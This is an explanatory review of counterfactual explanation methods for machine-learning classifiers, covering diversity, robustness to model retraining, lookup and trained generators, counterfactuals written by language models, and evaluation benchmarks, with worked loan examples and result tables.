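"Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations" compared DiCE with running a search for a single counterfactual from k random starts, using 500 cases from each of four datasets. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct for every k up to 10. With ten random starts on criminal justice data, which has only one numeric feature, most of the results were duplicates or invalid. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the original input than those from the random starts.

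Diverse counterfactuals aren't necessarily usable. In one example from census data, the starting point was a 22-year-old single woman with a service job. One counterfactual for a high income was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Another kept her age and sex but changed her to a married woman with a professional degree and a 57-hour working week.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tested DiCE's default weights on further data. Average validity was 96% or higher on three financial and census datasets, but as low as 68% on hospital triage records. The paper also used the counterfactuals to score each feature's importance. Lowering the diversity weight from 1.0 to 0.25 hardly changed these scores (the correlation between the new and original scores was above 0.96). The weight may therefore affect how far apart the counterfactuals are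 more than it affects which features score as important.

*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 30 methods that return several counterfactuals. Some put diversity into the objective, as DiCE does, while others rerun the search and exclude earlier answers. Methods that rely on randomness alone can return nearly identical answers. Even when diversity is part of the objective, asking for more counterfactuals eventually produces redundant ones. The review's main argument for offering several is that the user's needs are usually unknown. A weighted sum of distance, density and other qualities may produce a compromise that does badly on the quality that matters to the user, whereas several answers let them choose.

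Wang and colleagues tried to offer several counterfactuals while keeping them consistent for similar inputs. Their method, CEMSP, replaces an abnormal medical reading with the nearest end of its normal range, so a body mass index of 40 or 41 becomes 24.9. A logic solver then lists every minimal set of replacements that changes the class. The method assumes that moving a reading into its normal range never lowers the probability of the target class. It also needs a normal range or a typical target case to copy from, and income, for example, has no obvious normal range. On thyroid data, CEMSP returned only one counterfactual per patient.

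### When the lender retrains its model

With a debt of 10, the invented lender's applicant needs an income of 45 to reach the threshold score of 40. If the lender raises the threshold to 41 before the applicant gets the pay rise, it will refuse someone who did what the explanation described. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that such conflicting statements could leave the lender liable. A nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so it has only about an even chance of remaining valid if retraining is equally likely to move the boundary either way.

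Researchers have proposed many methods for finding counterfactuals that remain valid when the model changes, but they tested each method against changes they chose themselves. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) ran six such methods and two standard ones through the same tests. They trained five small networks on each of four numeric datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and FICO's HELOC credit data). They then made 25 changed versions of every network for each of eight kinds of change, or 1,000 changed models per dataset. The last column shows the average share of test predictions that switched class.

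| Kind of change | How they made it | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Retraining on cases drawn from the training data with replacement | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Retraining with a different number or width of layers | 4.69% |
| New start | Retraining on the same data from different random weights | 4.57% |
| Labels | Flipping 1%, 5% or 10% of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Training settings | Using other optimisers, learning rates or weight decay | 3.10% |
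| Added data | Adding a quarter to all of a reserved pool of cases | 2.18% |
| Deleted data | Removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the training cases | 1.87% |
| Small parameter changes | Shifting the parameters at random by at most 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% |

On the breast-cancer data, counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid after 96% of small parameter changes, but after only 50% of retrainings from a new start. For APΔS, a method that looks for nearby counterfactuals that withstand small random parameter changes, the figures were 94% and 11%. The 11% rate suggests that many of its counterfactuals depended on quirks of the original network, so retrained networks still placed them in the original class.

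### How robust methods gain stability

RobX, BetaRCE and RNCE all move the counterfactual away from the boundary, but they use different tests for whether it has moved far enough.

RobX makes small random changes to the candidate and records the current model's probability for the target class each time. The candidate's stability is the mean of these probabilities minus their standard deviation, so a mean of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08 gives a stability of 0.72. If the stability is below a chosen threshold, RobX moves the candidate towards a nearby training case that passes. In this form, the test does not guarantee that the candidate will keep its class under a retrained model. It relies on the assumption that a point surrounded by confident predictions will do so. The threshold has to suit the dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba set it to the median stability of the training cases in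 the target class for a balanced version, and to the 90th percentile for a strict one.

BetaRCE, introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024), tests a counterfactual on actual retrained models. It trains 32 models using the kinds of retraining the owner expects and counts how many give the counterfactual the desired class. A Beta distribution turns this count into a lower bound on the share of all such models that would do the same. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.94 if all 32 models give the desired class and 0.88 if one does not. If the required share is 0.9, BetaRCE therefore rejects the candidate after a single failure. It then runs a growing-spheres search outwards from the rejected counterfactual until it finds a point that passes.

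The guarantee covers only models retrained in the ways the owner listed. Even for these models, BetaRCE's counterfactuals fell short of the required 90% validity in one test, remaining valid 88.0% of the time on the HELOC data with bootstrap retraining. Stępka and colleagues attribute the gap to the confidence level, which allows for occasional errors. Repeated testing is another likely cause, because the search checks many candidates against the same 32 models and some will pass by luck.

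RNCE, designed by Jiang and colleagues, looks for a counterfactual that stays valid for every model whose parameters lie within a set distance of the current ones. For the invented lender, suppose that each weight may change by up to 0.02 and the threshold stays at 40. An applicant who earns 45 and owes 10 could then score as little as 0.98 × 45 − 0.52 × 10 = 38.9 and be refused. An income of about 46.2 is enough in every case, so the applicant would have to earn roughly £1,200 more a year to be certain of approval. For a neural network, RNCE uses an integer programme to check the worst case and searches for the nearest training case that passes.

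RNCE's guarantee covers every parameter change within the chosen limit, but only for networks with the same architecture. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the limit at 0.005. Full retraining usually moves the parameters much farther, even when the predictions hardly change. In a small side test, they compared the parameters of independently started networks with those of the original. The largest differences were between 0.62 and 0.96 on the breast-cancer and diabetes data, around a hundred times those after a brief update. When they required counterfactuals to withstand changes of that size, APΔS found none for any of the cases they tried. Widening the limit is therefore unlikely to produce a useful guarantee against retraining.

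### What stability costs the applicant

The next table averages over all eight kinds of change. Each cell gives how often an initially valid counterfactual stayed valid, then its average distance from the original input, with each feature scaled by its median absolute deviation.

| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 67.8%; 1.16 | 58.6%; 0.45 | 60.2%; 0.31 | 52.1%; 0.44 |
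| APΔS | 58.5%; 0.69 | 83.5%; 0.28 | 95.7%; 0.24 | 94.7%; 0.36 |
| RNCE | 98.5%; 1.57 | 97.9%; 1.34 | 98.9%; 0.86 | 99.2%; 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0%; 1.86 | 99.3%; 1.13 | 97.1%; 0.53 | 97.8%; 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9%; 1.92 | 100.0%; 1.36 | 99.9%; 0.80 | 100.0%; 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0%; 2.62 | 100.0%; 2.32 | 100.0%; 1.30 | 100.0%; 1.37 |

Balanced RobX nearly eliminated failures, but its counterfactuals were 1.7 to 3 times as far away as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. The strict version added at least another third to the distance for almost no gain. RNCE did well even under retraining, which its guarantee doesn't cover. Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that another way of retraining could therefore invalidate many of its counterfactuals.

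On every dataset except breast cancer, APΔS found counterfactuals that were both nearer than those from Wachter and colleagues' method and more likely to remain valid. That method's gradient search had evidently not found the nearest counterfactuals, so some of its fragility came from poor optimisation rather than from an unavoidable trade-off between distance and stability.

How RobX compares with BetaRCE depends on the dataset and on RobX's settings. In Stępka and colleagues' own experiments with bootstrap retraining, BetaRCE reached 93.7% stability on the diabetes data at a distance of 0.95, while RobX with its wider sampling reached 94.7% at 1.43. On HELOC, that version of RobX was both more stable (95.7% against 88.0%) and nearer (3.94 against 4.50), but with narrower sampling its stability fell to 81.4%.

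*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes the trade-off adjustable. It trains a generator, and the user then sets γ, the lowest average probability of the target class that an ensemble of models must give the counterfactual. Raising γ moves the counterfactual farther from the boundary without retraining the generator. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also describes a method that returns a region of counterfactuals. This suits applicants who can't hit a target exactly, such as someone who was told to earn £45,000 and gets a job paying £45,600.

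Kostrzewa and Zięba allowed every feature to change, including age in the diabetes data, and did not consider how long a change would take. If an applicant needs an extra year to reach a more stable counterfactual, the model may be retrained again during that year.

### How long each search took

Kostrzewa and Zięba also timed 3,093 requests per method on a MacBook Pro, using networks with only two hidden layers of 32 units. Among the methods they timed, ROAR-LIME fits a linear model around the input and guards against the worst change to that model's coefficients, while RBR guards against shifts in the data. The table gives the times in milliseconds.

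| Method | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNCE | 0.7 | 262 | 0.8 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 3.6 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Nearest real case | 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| BetaRCE | 15.9 | 19.8 | 35.9 |
| RobX, balanced | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| RobX, strict | 73 | 78 | 123 |
| ROAR-LIME | 74 | 86 | 151 |
| RBR | 1,860 | 1,754 | 2,900 |
| APΔS | 2,612 | 3,909 | 7,542 |

The gradient search took a median of 3.6 milliseconds, while Van Looveren and Klaise's basic search averaged 2.68 seconds on breast-cancer data. Much of the difference probably comes from tuning, because Kostrzewa and Zięba chose λ and the step size in advance on separate cases, and their timings exclude that tuning.

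The timings also exclude training BetaRCE's 32 models, which the owner has to repeat whenever the current model or the expected kind of retraining changes. RNCE's mean time is much higher than its median because, on the first request for each network, it checks the training cases and stores those that pass. This work averages about 40 seconds for each of the 20 networks, and every further explanation takes less than a millisecond.

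## Replacing the search with lookup or a trained generator

The lookup that makes RNCE so fast also works without the robustness test. A program can return the nearest real case that the model places in the target class. Suppose three of the invented lender's approved customers had incomes and debts, in thousands of pounds, of (47, 10), (44, 6) and (60, 0). The refused applicant earns 30 and owes 10, so these records are 17, 18 and 40 away under absolute distance. The program returns the first record, and the lender tells the applicant to earn £47,000.

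The program queries the model once for each stored record and saves the predictions. Each explanation then takes only some arithmetic, with no gradient, λ or step size. The counterfactual is always valid, and a real person had that income and debt.

But an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The gap tends to widen with more features, because a stored record rarely matches the applicant on everything except the feature that matters. *Relax* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) plots validity against the number of altered features, and lookup changed so many that it fell outside the range of the charts. A program could reset some of the altered features to the applicant's values, as growing spheres does, but the result would no longer be a real case.

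Lookup can also fail when some features must stay fixed. If the debt has to remain at 10 and no approved customer owed exactly that, the program finds nothing, even though a higher income would lead to approval.

The program also has to keep the training data and the model's predictions available, and every answer discloses a real customer's record. Removing the name may not be enough, since a rare combination of job, age and postcode can identify someone. Listing only the differences doesn't help either, because the applicant can fill in the rest from their own application.

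### A generator that learns from yes or no

Instead of storing cases, a program can train a neural network to turn any input into a counterfactual. Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, do this with query access alone. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and learns which actions pay off. Here, the action is to propose a counterfactual, and one training step runs as follows:

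1. An encoder, trained beforehand as half of an autoencoder, compresses the original input into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. For census records, the list has 15 numbers.
2. The actor, the network that will become the generator, reads this list together with the original class, the target class and any limits on the features. It outputs a new list.
3. The decoder turns the new list into feature values, and the program adjusts them to respect the limits.
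4. The program queries the classifier. The reward is 1 if the classifier assigns the target class and 0 if it doesn't.
5. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the actor's inputs and output.
6. The program adjusts the actor to reduce

−(reward predicted by the critic) + 0.5 × sparsity loss + 0.5 × consistency loss

The last step is possible because the critic is a differentiable network. A reward of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so the actor follows the critic's gradient instead. This works even when the classifier is a random forest or when step 3 rounds an age to a whole number.

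The sparsity loss adds the absolute changes in the numeric features to the number of changed categories. To compute the consistency loss, the program encodes the finished counterfactual again and measures how far the result is from the actor's list. A large gap suggests that the decoder has produced something unlike its training data.

For the first 100 steps, the program tries random lists to give the critic a wide range of proposals to train on. It then adds a little noise to the actor's output to keep exploring. It also stores up to 128,000 past attempts and trains on random samples of them, so each query can be used more than once.

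The sparsity weight still has to balance validity against the size of the change. In a version without the autoencoder, raising this weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered average validity from 96% to 85%. Samoilescu and colleagues used the same weights for all their tabular datasets, but raised the sparsity weight to 7.5 for handwritten digits and 20 for faces.

### Passing in the limits

The actor receives the limits as a list of numbers called the conditioning vector. Each numeric feature has two numbers, the most it may fall and the most it may rise, as fractions of its range in the data. If ages in the data run from 10 to 60, a 40-year-old whose age may rise by up to five years but not fall gets 0 and 0.1. If both numbers are 0, the feature must stay the same. Each categorical feature has one number per category, which is 1 if the counterfactual may use that category and 0 if not.

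During training, the program draws these limits at random, so a single generator learns to handle many combinations. One example is a 40-year-old salesman with a high school education. The limits allowed his age to rise to 45, his education to go as far as a master's degree, and his job to change to white-collar or administrative work. The generator proposed a master's degree and a white-collar job, which moved his predicted income above $50,000.

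Step 3 enforces the limits as hard constraints by clipping numbers and choosing only permitted categories. The generator isn't guaranteed to reach the target class, though, and checking whether it has takes one more query to the classifier.

For a given input, a trained generator always returns the same counterfactual. To get several different ones, Samoilescu and colleagues draw random limits within those the user allows, which lowered validity on the census data from 98.6% to 97.5%.

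### Five datasets and five classifiers

Samoilescu and colleagues tested the generator on logistic regression, a decision tree, a linear support vector classifier, a random forest and XGBoost, using up to 1,000 test cases from each of five datasets. On the census data (Adult), counterfactuals could only increase age and could not change race, sex, marital status or family relationship. The table shows validity averaged over the classifiers and three random seeds.

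| Method | Adult | Breast cancer | Forest cover | Bank marketing | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 91.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DiCE, random search | 99.9% | 100% | 92.7% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| DiCE, genetic search | 33.9% | 60.9% | 72.1% | 91.0% | 40.9% |
| LORE | 18.1% | 26.0% | 15.2% | 19.1% | 9.5% |
| Trained generator | 98.6% | 99.2% | 86.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |

Lookup failed for 9% of the census cases, presumably because no stored record in the target class matched all the fixed features. The generator had its lowest validity on the forest cover data, which has seven classes of very unequal size.

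LORE generates artificial cases around the input, fits a decision tree to them and reads counterfactual rules from the tree. A change that alters the tree's prediction may not alter the classifier's. Samoilescu and colleagues cut LORE's population of artificial cases to a tenth and stopped every search after ten seconds, so their results for LORE are a poor guide to what it can do.

DiCE's random search matched or beat the generator's validity on every dataset, but its numeric changes were often much larger. On the census data, random search changed 5% of the categorical features, compared with 11% for the generator and 20% for lookup. The average numeric distance, with each feature measured in standard deviations, was 1.76 for random search, 0.19 for the generator and 0.39 for lookup. Samoilescu and colleagues describe the generator's answers as sparser than lookup's on every dataset, for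 both numeric and categorical features, but on the bank data both methods changed about the same share of categorical features (23% and 22%).

They also compared each set of counterfactuals with the real cases of its target class. On the breast-cancer and spam data, lookup's counterfactuals resembled the class as a whole less than the generator's did, even though lookup returns real cases. This is probably because lookup picks the members of a class closest to the other class, and these may be unusual.

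The generator explained all the cases in a few seconds, excluding training time, whereas the other methods took up to 2.7 hours per run.

### When training pays for itself

Training took 100,000 steps with 128 counterfactuals each, and every counterfactual needs a query, which makes 12.8 million. (Labelling the original inputs adds about 26,000 for the census data if the program stores the labels.) Each explanation then takes two queries, one to classify the original input and one to check the answer. The generator therefore saves queries once the number of cases exceeds

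training queries / (queries per search − 2)

The table applies this to searches from earlier sections. Their query counts come from different datasets and classifiers, so the results show only the order of magnitude.

| Search | Queries per case | Cases needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient search with estimated slopes, 30 features | 165,000 | 78 |
| Growing spheres, diabetes data | 27,463 | 466 |
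| GeCo, census data | 15,300 | 837 |
| Prototype loss alone, 30 features | 182 | 71,000 |
| ACE, diabetes data | 72 | 183,000 |

A bank that explains every refusal may reach the smaller numbers of cases within weeks. An auditor with 50 cases would do better with any search in the table, and an applicant with one case has no use for a generator. The training queries take about 71 minutes on a local model that answers each in a third of a millisecond. Through an interface that allows ten queries per second and charges a tenth of a penny for each, they would take about 15 days and cost £12,800.

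When the bank replaces its classifier, it has to retrain the actor and the critic, because they learned from the old classifier's outputs. It can keep the autoencoder, which depends only on the data. For a bank that retrains its classifier every month, training a new generator each time would be less efficient than using GeCo to explain 500 refusals a month, but more efficient for 1,000. Continuing from the old actor might take fewer steps than starting afresh, but Samoilescu and colleagues did not test this. Lookup needs only new labels for its stored records, which takes about 26,000 queries for the census data.

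Until the bank retrains the generator, it will keep producing counterfactuals for the old classifier, which is no longer in use. Checking each counterfactual against the new classifier catches those that don't change the decision, but not those that involve larger changes than are now necessary.

### Other ways to train once

If the classifier is differentiable and the developer can read its gradients, the program can train the generator without a critic. It passes each proposed counterfactual through the classifier and uses the gradient of the prediction loss to adjust the generator directly. Training should need fewer proposals because the gradient shows how to change each one, not just whether it succeeded. This method doesn't work with random forests, XGBoost or steps such as rounding. According to the survey by Chuang and colleagues, such generators often train against a discriminator,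 a second network that learns to spot counterfactuals unlike the real data.

A developer can also train the generator and the classifier together, with one loss for accurate predictions and another for valid, nearby counterfactuals. Each new version of the classifier then comes with its own generator. But only the classifier's developer can do this, and the method can't explain a model already in use. The shared training may also change the classifier's decisions. Counterfactual training, described earlier, changes the classifier too, but still needs a search for every explanation.

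Chuang and colleagues warn that an explainer trained once for all cases may give worse answers than a separate search for each case, because it learns general patterns. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence on this with their program ReLAX. It also uses reinforcement learning, but its agent changes one feature at a time, choosing the feature and then the amount. One version applies the same policy to every case, while another starts from that policy and trains further on artificial points around each case. On house prices, under the easiest of three targets, validity was 81% without the extra training and 87% with it, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

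ReLAX saved a modest amount of time when training was included. Chen and colleagues report 1,500 seconds for the shared policy and 1,320 for the version with extra training, compared with 2,100 for LORE and 2,280 for MACE. The 1,320-second figure presumably omits the time spent training the shared policy, which has to come first.

*FASTER-CE* (Sharma, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) trains part of the process and keeps a short search. The program samples many points in an autoencoder's compressed space, decodes them and labels them with the classifier. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from the compressed numbers. To explain a case, it steps in the direction in which the linear model's prediction changes fastest, querying the real classifier until the class changes. A poor linear fit can make the search longer or cause it to fail, but any counterfactual it finds has been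 confirmed by the real classifier. If the classifier changes, only the labels and the linear model need replacing.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

A gradient search can't move smoothly from "dull" to "gripping", because no words lie in between. A language model can write the altered sentence directly, without being trained for the particular classifier. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tests this with BERT, an older and smaller language model, as the classifier. The program prompts a larger model for a minimal edit and checks whether it changes BERT's prediction. If it doesn't, the program returns the edit with feedback and prompts the model again, up to a set number of rounds.

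The table compares a single request with iFlip. Llama 3.3 70B generates the texts, and its own written criticism serves as the feedback. Each cell gives the share of texts whose class changed, then the similarity in meaning to the original (maximum 1).

| Text | Single request | iFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92%; 0.87 | 99.6%; 0.90 |
| News articles, four topics | 42%; 0.71 | 90%; 0.53 |
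| Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | 40%; 0.90 | 57%; 0.82 |
| Sentence pairs, second sentence edited | 53%; 0.93 | 68%; 0.86 |

The classifier for the sentence pairs decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing one word rarely changes that relation, whereas replacing a few adjectives can change a review's sentiment.

Most of the improvement seems to come from repeating the request rather than from the feedback. With a smaller model, OLMo2-7B, a single request changed the class of 31% of the news articles. Repeated requests raised the rate to 74%, with or without the model's own criticism as feedback. Feedback helped more when the program edited the first sentence of a pair, raising the rate from 51% to 64%. Wang and colleagues also found that later rounds sometimes undid a success, so the program should stop at the first one.

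Each round needs only one query to the classifier, unless the feedback lists important words, since identifying them requires extra queries or gradients. Most of the computation shifts to the language model, which writes every attempt and, in this version, also the criticism.

### Models that explain their own decisions

When the classifier is itself a language model, a user can ask it what would have changed its answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked this of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then gave each model its own altered text in a fresh conversation to check whether it produced the intended answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Edit size is a share of the text's length, averaged over the valid counterfactuals.

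| Task | Valid | Size of edit | Valid if the earlier conversation stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions about a person | 90% | 30% | 77% |
| Income above $50,000 | 67% | 9% | 99% |
| Financial tweets | 88% | 48% | 71% |
| Film reviews | 94% | 42% | 86% |
| Sentence pairs | 87% | 38% | 69% |
| School mathematics | 13% | 5% | 61% |

In one math problem, the model had to change the text so that the answer would be 25. It raised a starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, but its own answer to the changed problem was 26.

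The check needs a fresh conversation because a model whose promise is still in the conversation may repeat the promised answer instead of working it out. The last column shows this effect in the mathematics task, where Mistral Small went from 0% to 86%.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on the six tasks, and the larger one produced valid counterfactuals more often in 12 of the 18 comparisons. These results don't support their statement that smaller models tended to do so more often. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer advantage for size in ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer 4%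 of the time and the largest 89%. With the plain prompt, the largest models of the two families altered 12% and 22% of the review.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the words behind their decision and then edit only those. This usually made the edits smaller, but it raised validity over the plain prompt in 11 of 20 settings and lowered it in the other 9. *Macro* (2026) trains the model instead, using preferences between counterfactuals in several languages. In its tests, a counterfactual counts as valid only if the model gives the requested label. With more than two classes, this is stricter than accepting any change of label.

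Nobody can list every possible edit to free text, so these studies can't measure how much smaller a valid edit could have been. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* avoids this problem by using three small tables on income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each. Each table contains every combination of the permitted values, between 1,600 and 1,936 rows. Having a model classify every row reveals its true nearest counterfactual for each case.

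When prompted only for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 gave a valid one every time, but its changes were much larger than necessary. On house prices, its answers overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of 42% of the greatest distance in the table. For raising a valuation above $1.5 million, its answer was the largest house in the table 46% of the time. When o3 was prompted for the smallest change, its valid answers overshot by only 1% to 2%, but only about 40% of its answers were valid. Across all seven models, prompting for the smallest change lowered average validity on the income data from 97% to 36%. With this prompt, the models found the exact nearest counterfactual only 15% of the time.

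In a separate test, o3 picked the nearest of four candidates correctly in all 1,000 trials, so arithmetic doesn't explain its failures. The paper suggests that the models don't predict their own answers. Thirty samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning contained no attempt to do so, and often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

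## Judging a counterfactual before anyone relies on it

A search, a lookup and a trained generator can each return a poor counterfactual, and a good score on one measure can hide a failure on another. The first check is whether the counterfactual changes the decision, because how much an applicant would have to change is irrelevant if the lender would still refuse them.

### Coverage and validity

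Coverage is the share of requests for which a method returns a changed input. Kostrzewa and Zięba report it separately from validity, the share of returned inputs that the model places in the target class. Multiplying the two gives the share of requests that produce a working counterfactual. In their wine-quality tests, ROAR-LIME had full coverage, but only 72.8% of its counterfactuals were valid. The valid ones stayed valid 93.1% of the time when the model changed. Counting the invalid ones as failures lowers that figure to 67.8%, below the figure for plain lookup.

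Missing answers also distort every average taken over the solved cases. Suppose five refused applicants are close to the boundary and five are far from it. One method solves all ten cases, at a distance of 1 for the near group and 5 for the far group, so its average is 3. A second method solves only the near group, at a distance of 1.5, so its average is half as large even though its answer was worse in every case both methods solved. A fair comparison uses only the cases both methods solved and also reports how many each method failed to solve.

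A search can fail to find a valid counterfactual for many inputs. Liedeker and colleagues used Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method to prepare their rating study, and it found valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in the obesity data and 25 of 60 heart patients. Participants rated only a selection of these counterfactuals.

Rounding can make a valid answer invalid, so the program should convert the answer to ordinary units and round it to legal values before checking validity, as the generator of Samoilescu and colleagues does. Even then, validity means little by itself. A program that gave every applicant the answer "earn £1 million" would score 100% for validity with the invented lender, provided no applicant had very large debts.

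### Distance, sparsity and plausibility

A method usually does best on the distance measure it minimises. Proximity scores also can't be compared directly between datasets. Kostrzewa and Zięba divide the total distance by the number of features, so changing only a person's pay counts a tenth as much in a table with 20 features as the same change does in a table with two.

A sparsity score is the number or share of features changed, so a lower score means a sparser counterfactual. A change of £1 counts the same as a change of £50,000, so a method can score well by pushing one feature to an extreme. If the program counts columns after one-hot encoding, a move from renting to owning counts as two changes.

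Plausibility has many rival measures. Liedeker and colleagues include one they call closeness, the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training cases, whatever their class. A counterfactual just outside a cluster of refused applicants therefore scores well, even if it resembles no approved applicant. Their trust score deals with this by dividing the distance to the nearest cases of another class by the distance to the nearest cases of the predicted class. If the nearest refused applicants are 1 away and the nearest approved ones are 2 away, the trust score is 0.5, and any score below 1 is a warning. A density score has the opposite weakness, since a program could do very well by giving every applicant the same typical approved customer as a counterfactual.

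Liedeker and colleagues also compute an oracle score, which multiplies the explained model's probability for the target class by that of a second, independently trained model. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.54. A low score may reveal a quirk of the explained model, but an applicant judged only by that model would still get the loan.

### Repeated runs and practical use

A user can test stability by running the search ten times with different random seeds and averaging the distances between the answers. A program without randomness always scores zero, even if its answer is bad, so the test should also include slightly altered copies of the input. The package page for *CEL*, software for comparing counterfactual methods, lists measures of validity, sparsity, distance, density and outliers, but none for stability across repeated runs.

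People also infer more from a counterfactual than it supports. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant advised to raise an account balance to $14,000. The applicant may assume that $15,000 would also work and that similar applicants would get similar advice. The first assumption requires the model to be monotone, meaning that a higher balance never hurts, and the second requires stability around the input. A complex model may satisfy neither requirement, even though the advice about $14,000 is correct.

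The hardest property to score is whether a person can act on the counterfactual. A program can check that age hasn't decreased and that fixed features haven't changed, but it can't check whether an applicant's employer will agree to a raise. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) add in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual gives people the feature values they need to reach, but not the actions that would get them there. They propose searching for the smallest set of actions instead, using a causal model to work out what else each action would change.

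### The CEL benchmark

Researchers usually test their methods on their own choice of data, models and measures, so published scores are hard to compare. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran 14 methods under one protocol. Ten explain single cases, two look for a change that works across a whole dataset, and two do so for groups within it. The 18 datasets range from 178 wines to 93,888 loans. The model predicts a class in 13 of them and a number in the other five.

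Furman and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on each dataset. They explained a logistic regression and a neural network for classification, and a linear regression and a neural network for numerical predictions. When a dataset had more than two classes, they kept only two. They measured density with a masked autoregressive flow, a type of normalising flow, fitted to the classes the model predicted.

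The next table gives their findings for seven of the single-case methods on seven classification datasets, averaged over both types of model. CADEX builds constrained adversarial examples, and SACE adapts existing cases.

| Measure | Did best | Did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Most methods, at 100% | CADEX on data with categories; Artelt and Hammer's density method, which varied most |
| Distance | CADEX, then PPCEF and C-CHVAE | SACE, by a wide margin |
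| Features changed | DiCE, then the prototype method and CADEX | – |
| Density | PPCEF and C-CHVAE | DiCE and CADEX |
| Average time | C-CHVAE (11.70 seconds), then CADEX | The prototype method (474.4 seconds) |

No method led on every measure. CADEX and the method of Wachter and colleagues found close counterfactuals, but these could fall where real cases are rare. PPCEF came second on distance and also had high density, so closeness and density don't always conflict. But density was scored with a flow, as in PPCEF's original tests, which probably favours PPCEF, and Furman helped to design the method. In the benchmark's conclusions, SACE adheres most strongly to the real data, but in the density results, PPCEF and C-CHVAE stand out. The most likely reason is that the conclusions use a different measure of plausibility.

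The methods for groups and whole datasets show that averaging only over successes can make an unreliable method look good. Of the two group methods, T-CREx produced closer and more plausible counterfactuals than GLANCE, but only in the few cases where it succeeded. AReS, which seeks one fixed change for everybody, also gave closer counterfactuals when it worked, but on the census data it worked only 17% of the time. GLOBE-CE, which finds a shared direction but lets each person move a different distance along it, produced valid counterfactuals almost every time.

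In the regression tests, each search had to raise a prediction by 20% of the target's range. Wachter and colleagues' method and CEARM, which is based on Bayesian optimisation, both missed the requested value by about 0.1 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, which is half the requested rise. Furman and colleagues conclude that Wachter and colleagues' method dominates on every measure, but they also call the two methods comparable on accuracy. The clear advantages of Wachter and colleagues' method were in density and time. It took 7.4 seconds, compared with 69.5 for CEARM.

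### What the timings cover

The benchmark is inconsistent about which method is fastest. In the results it is C-CHVAE, at 11.70 seconds, but in the conclusions it is Wachter and colleagues' method, at under a second. That method is not among the seven in the classification comparison, and it took 7.4 seconds on regression, so the sub-second figure presumably comes from other classification runs.

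The main text doesn't define what one timing covers. The example on CEL's package page passes an entire test set to a method in one call, which suggests that each time is for a batch. The data sizes are consistent with this. A fifth of the HELOC credit data is about 2,100 cases, and roughly half would need an explanation. Spread over 1,000 cases, 474 seconds is about half a second each, not far from Van Looveren and Klaise's 2019 timings on breast-cancer data. If 474 seconds were for one case, the method would be more than a thousand times slower than it was in 2019. The main text also doesn't specify whether the times include training the generative models that C-CHVAE and PPCEF rely on.

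Van Looveren and Klaise introduced the prototype method to speed up the search, and they compared it with the same search without prototypes. CEL, where the prototype method came last, compares it with methods of other kinds. Some of these, such as PPCEF, work on many cases at once, while the prototype method searches separately for each. In a 2021 paper with Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise described separate searches as impractical for large amounts of data.

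The implementation may have added to the time. CEL's models run in PyTorch, a software framework for neural networks. If the benchmark's version of the prototype method treats these models as black boxes, having to estimate gradients would slow it down, unless it drops the prediction loss. Its time therefore depends heavily on settings that the main text doesn't give. The 474 seconds are good evidence that this version, as run here, is slow for large batches, but weaker evidence of how long one applicant would wait.

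### Do people learn from counterfactuals?

All these measures leave out the person who reads the explanation. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of those papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested the specific properties their method was meant to improve.

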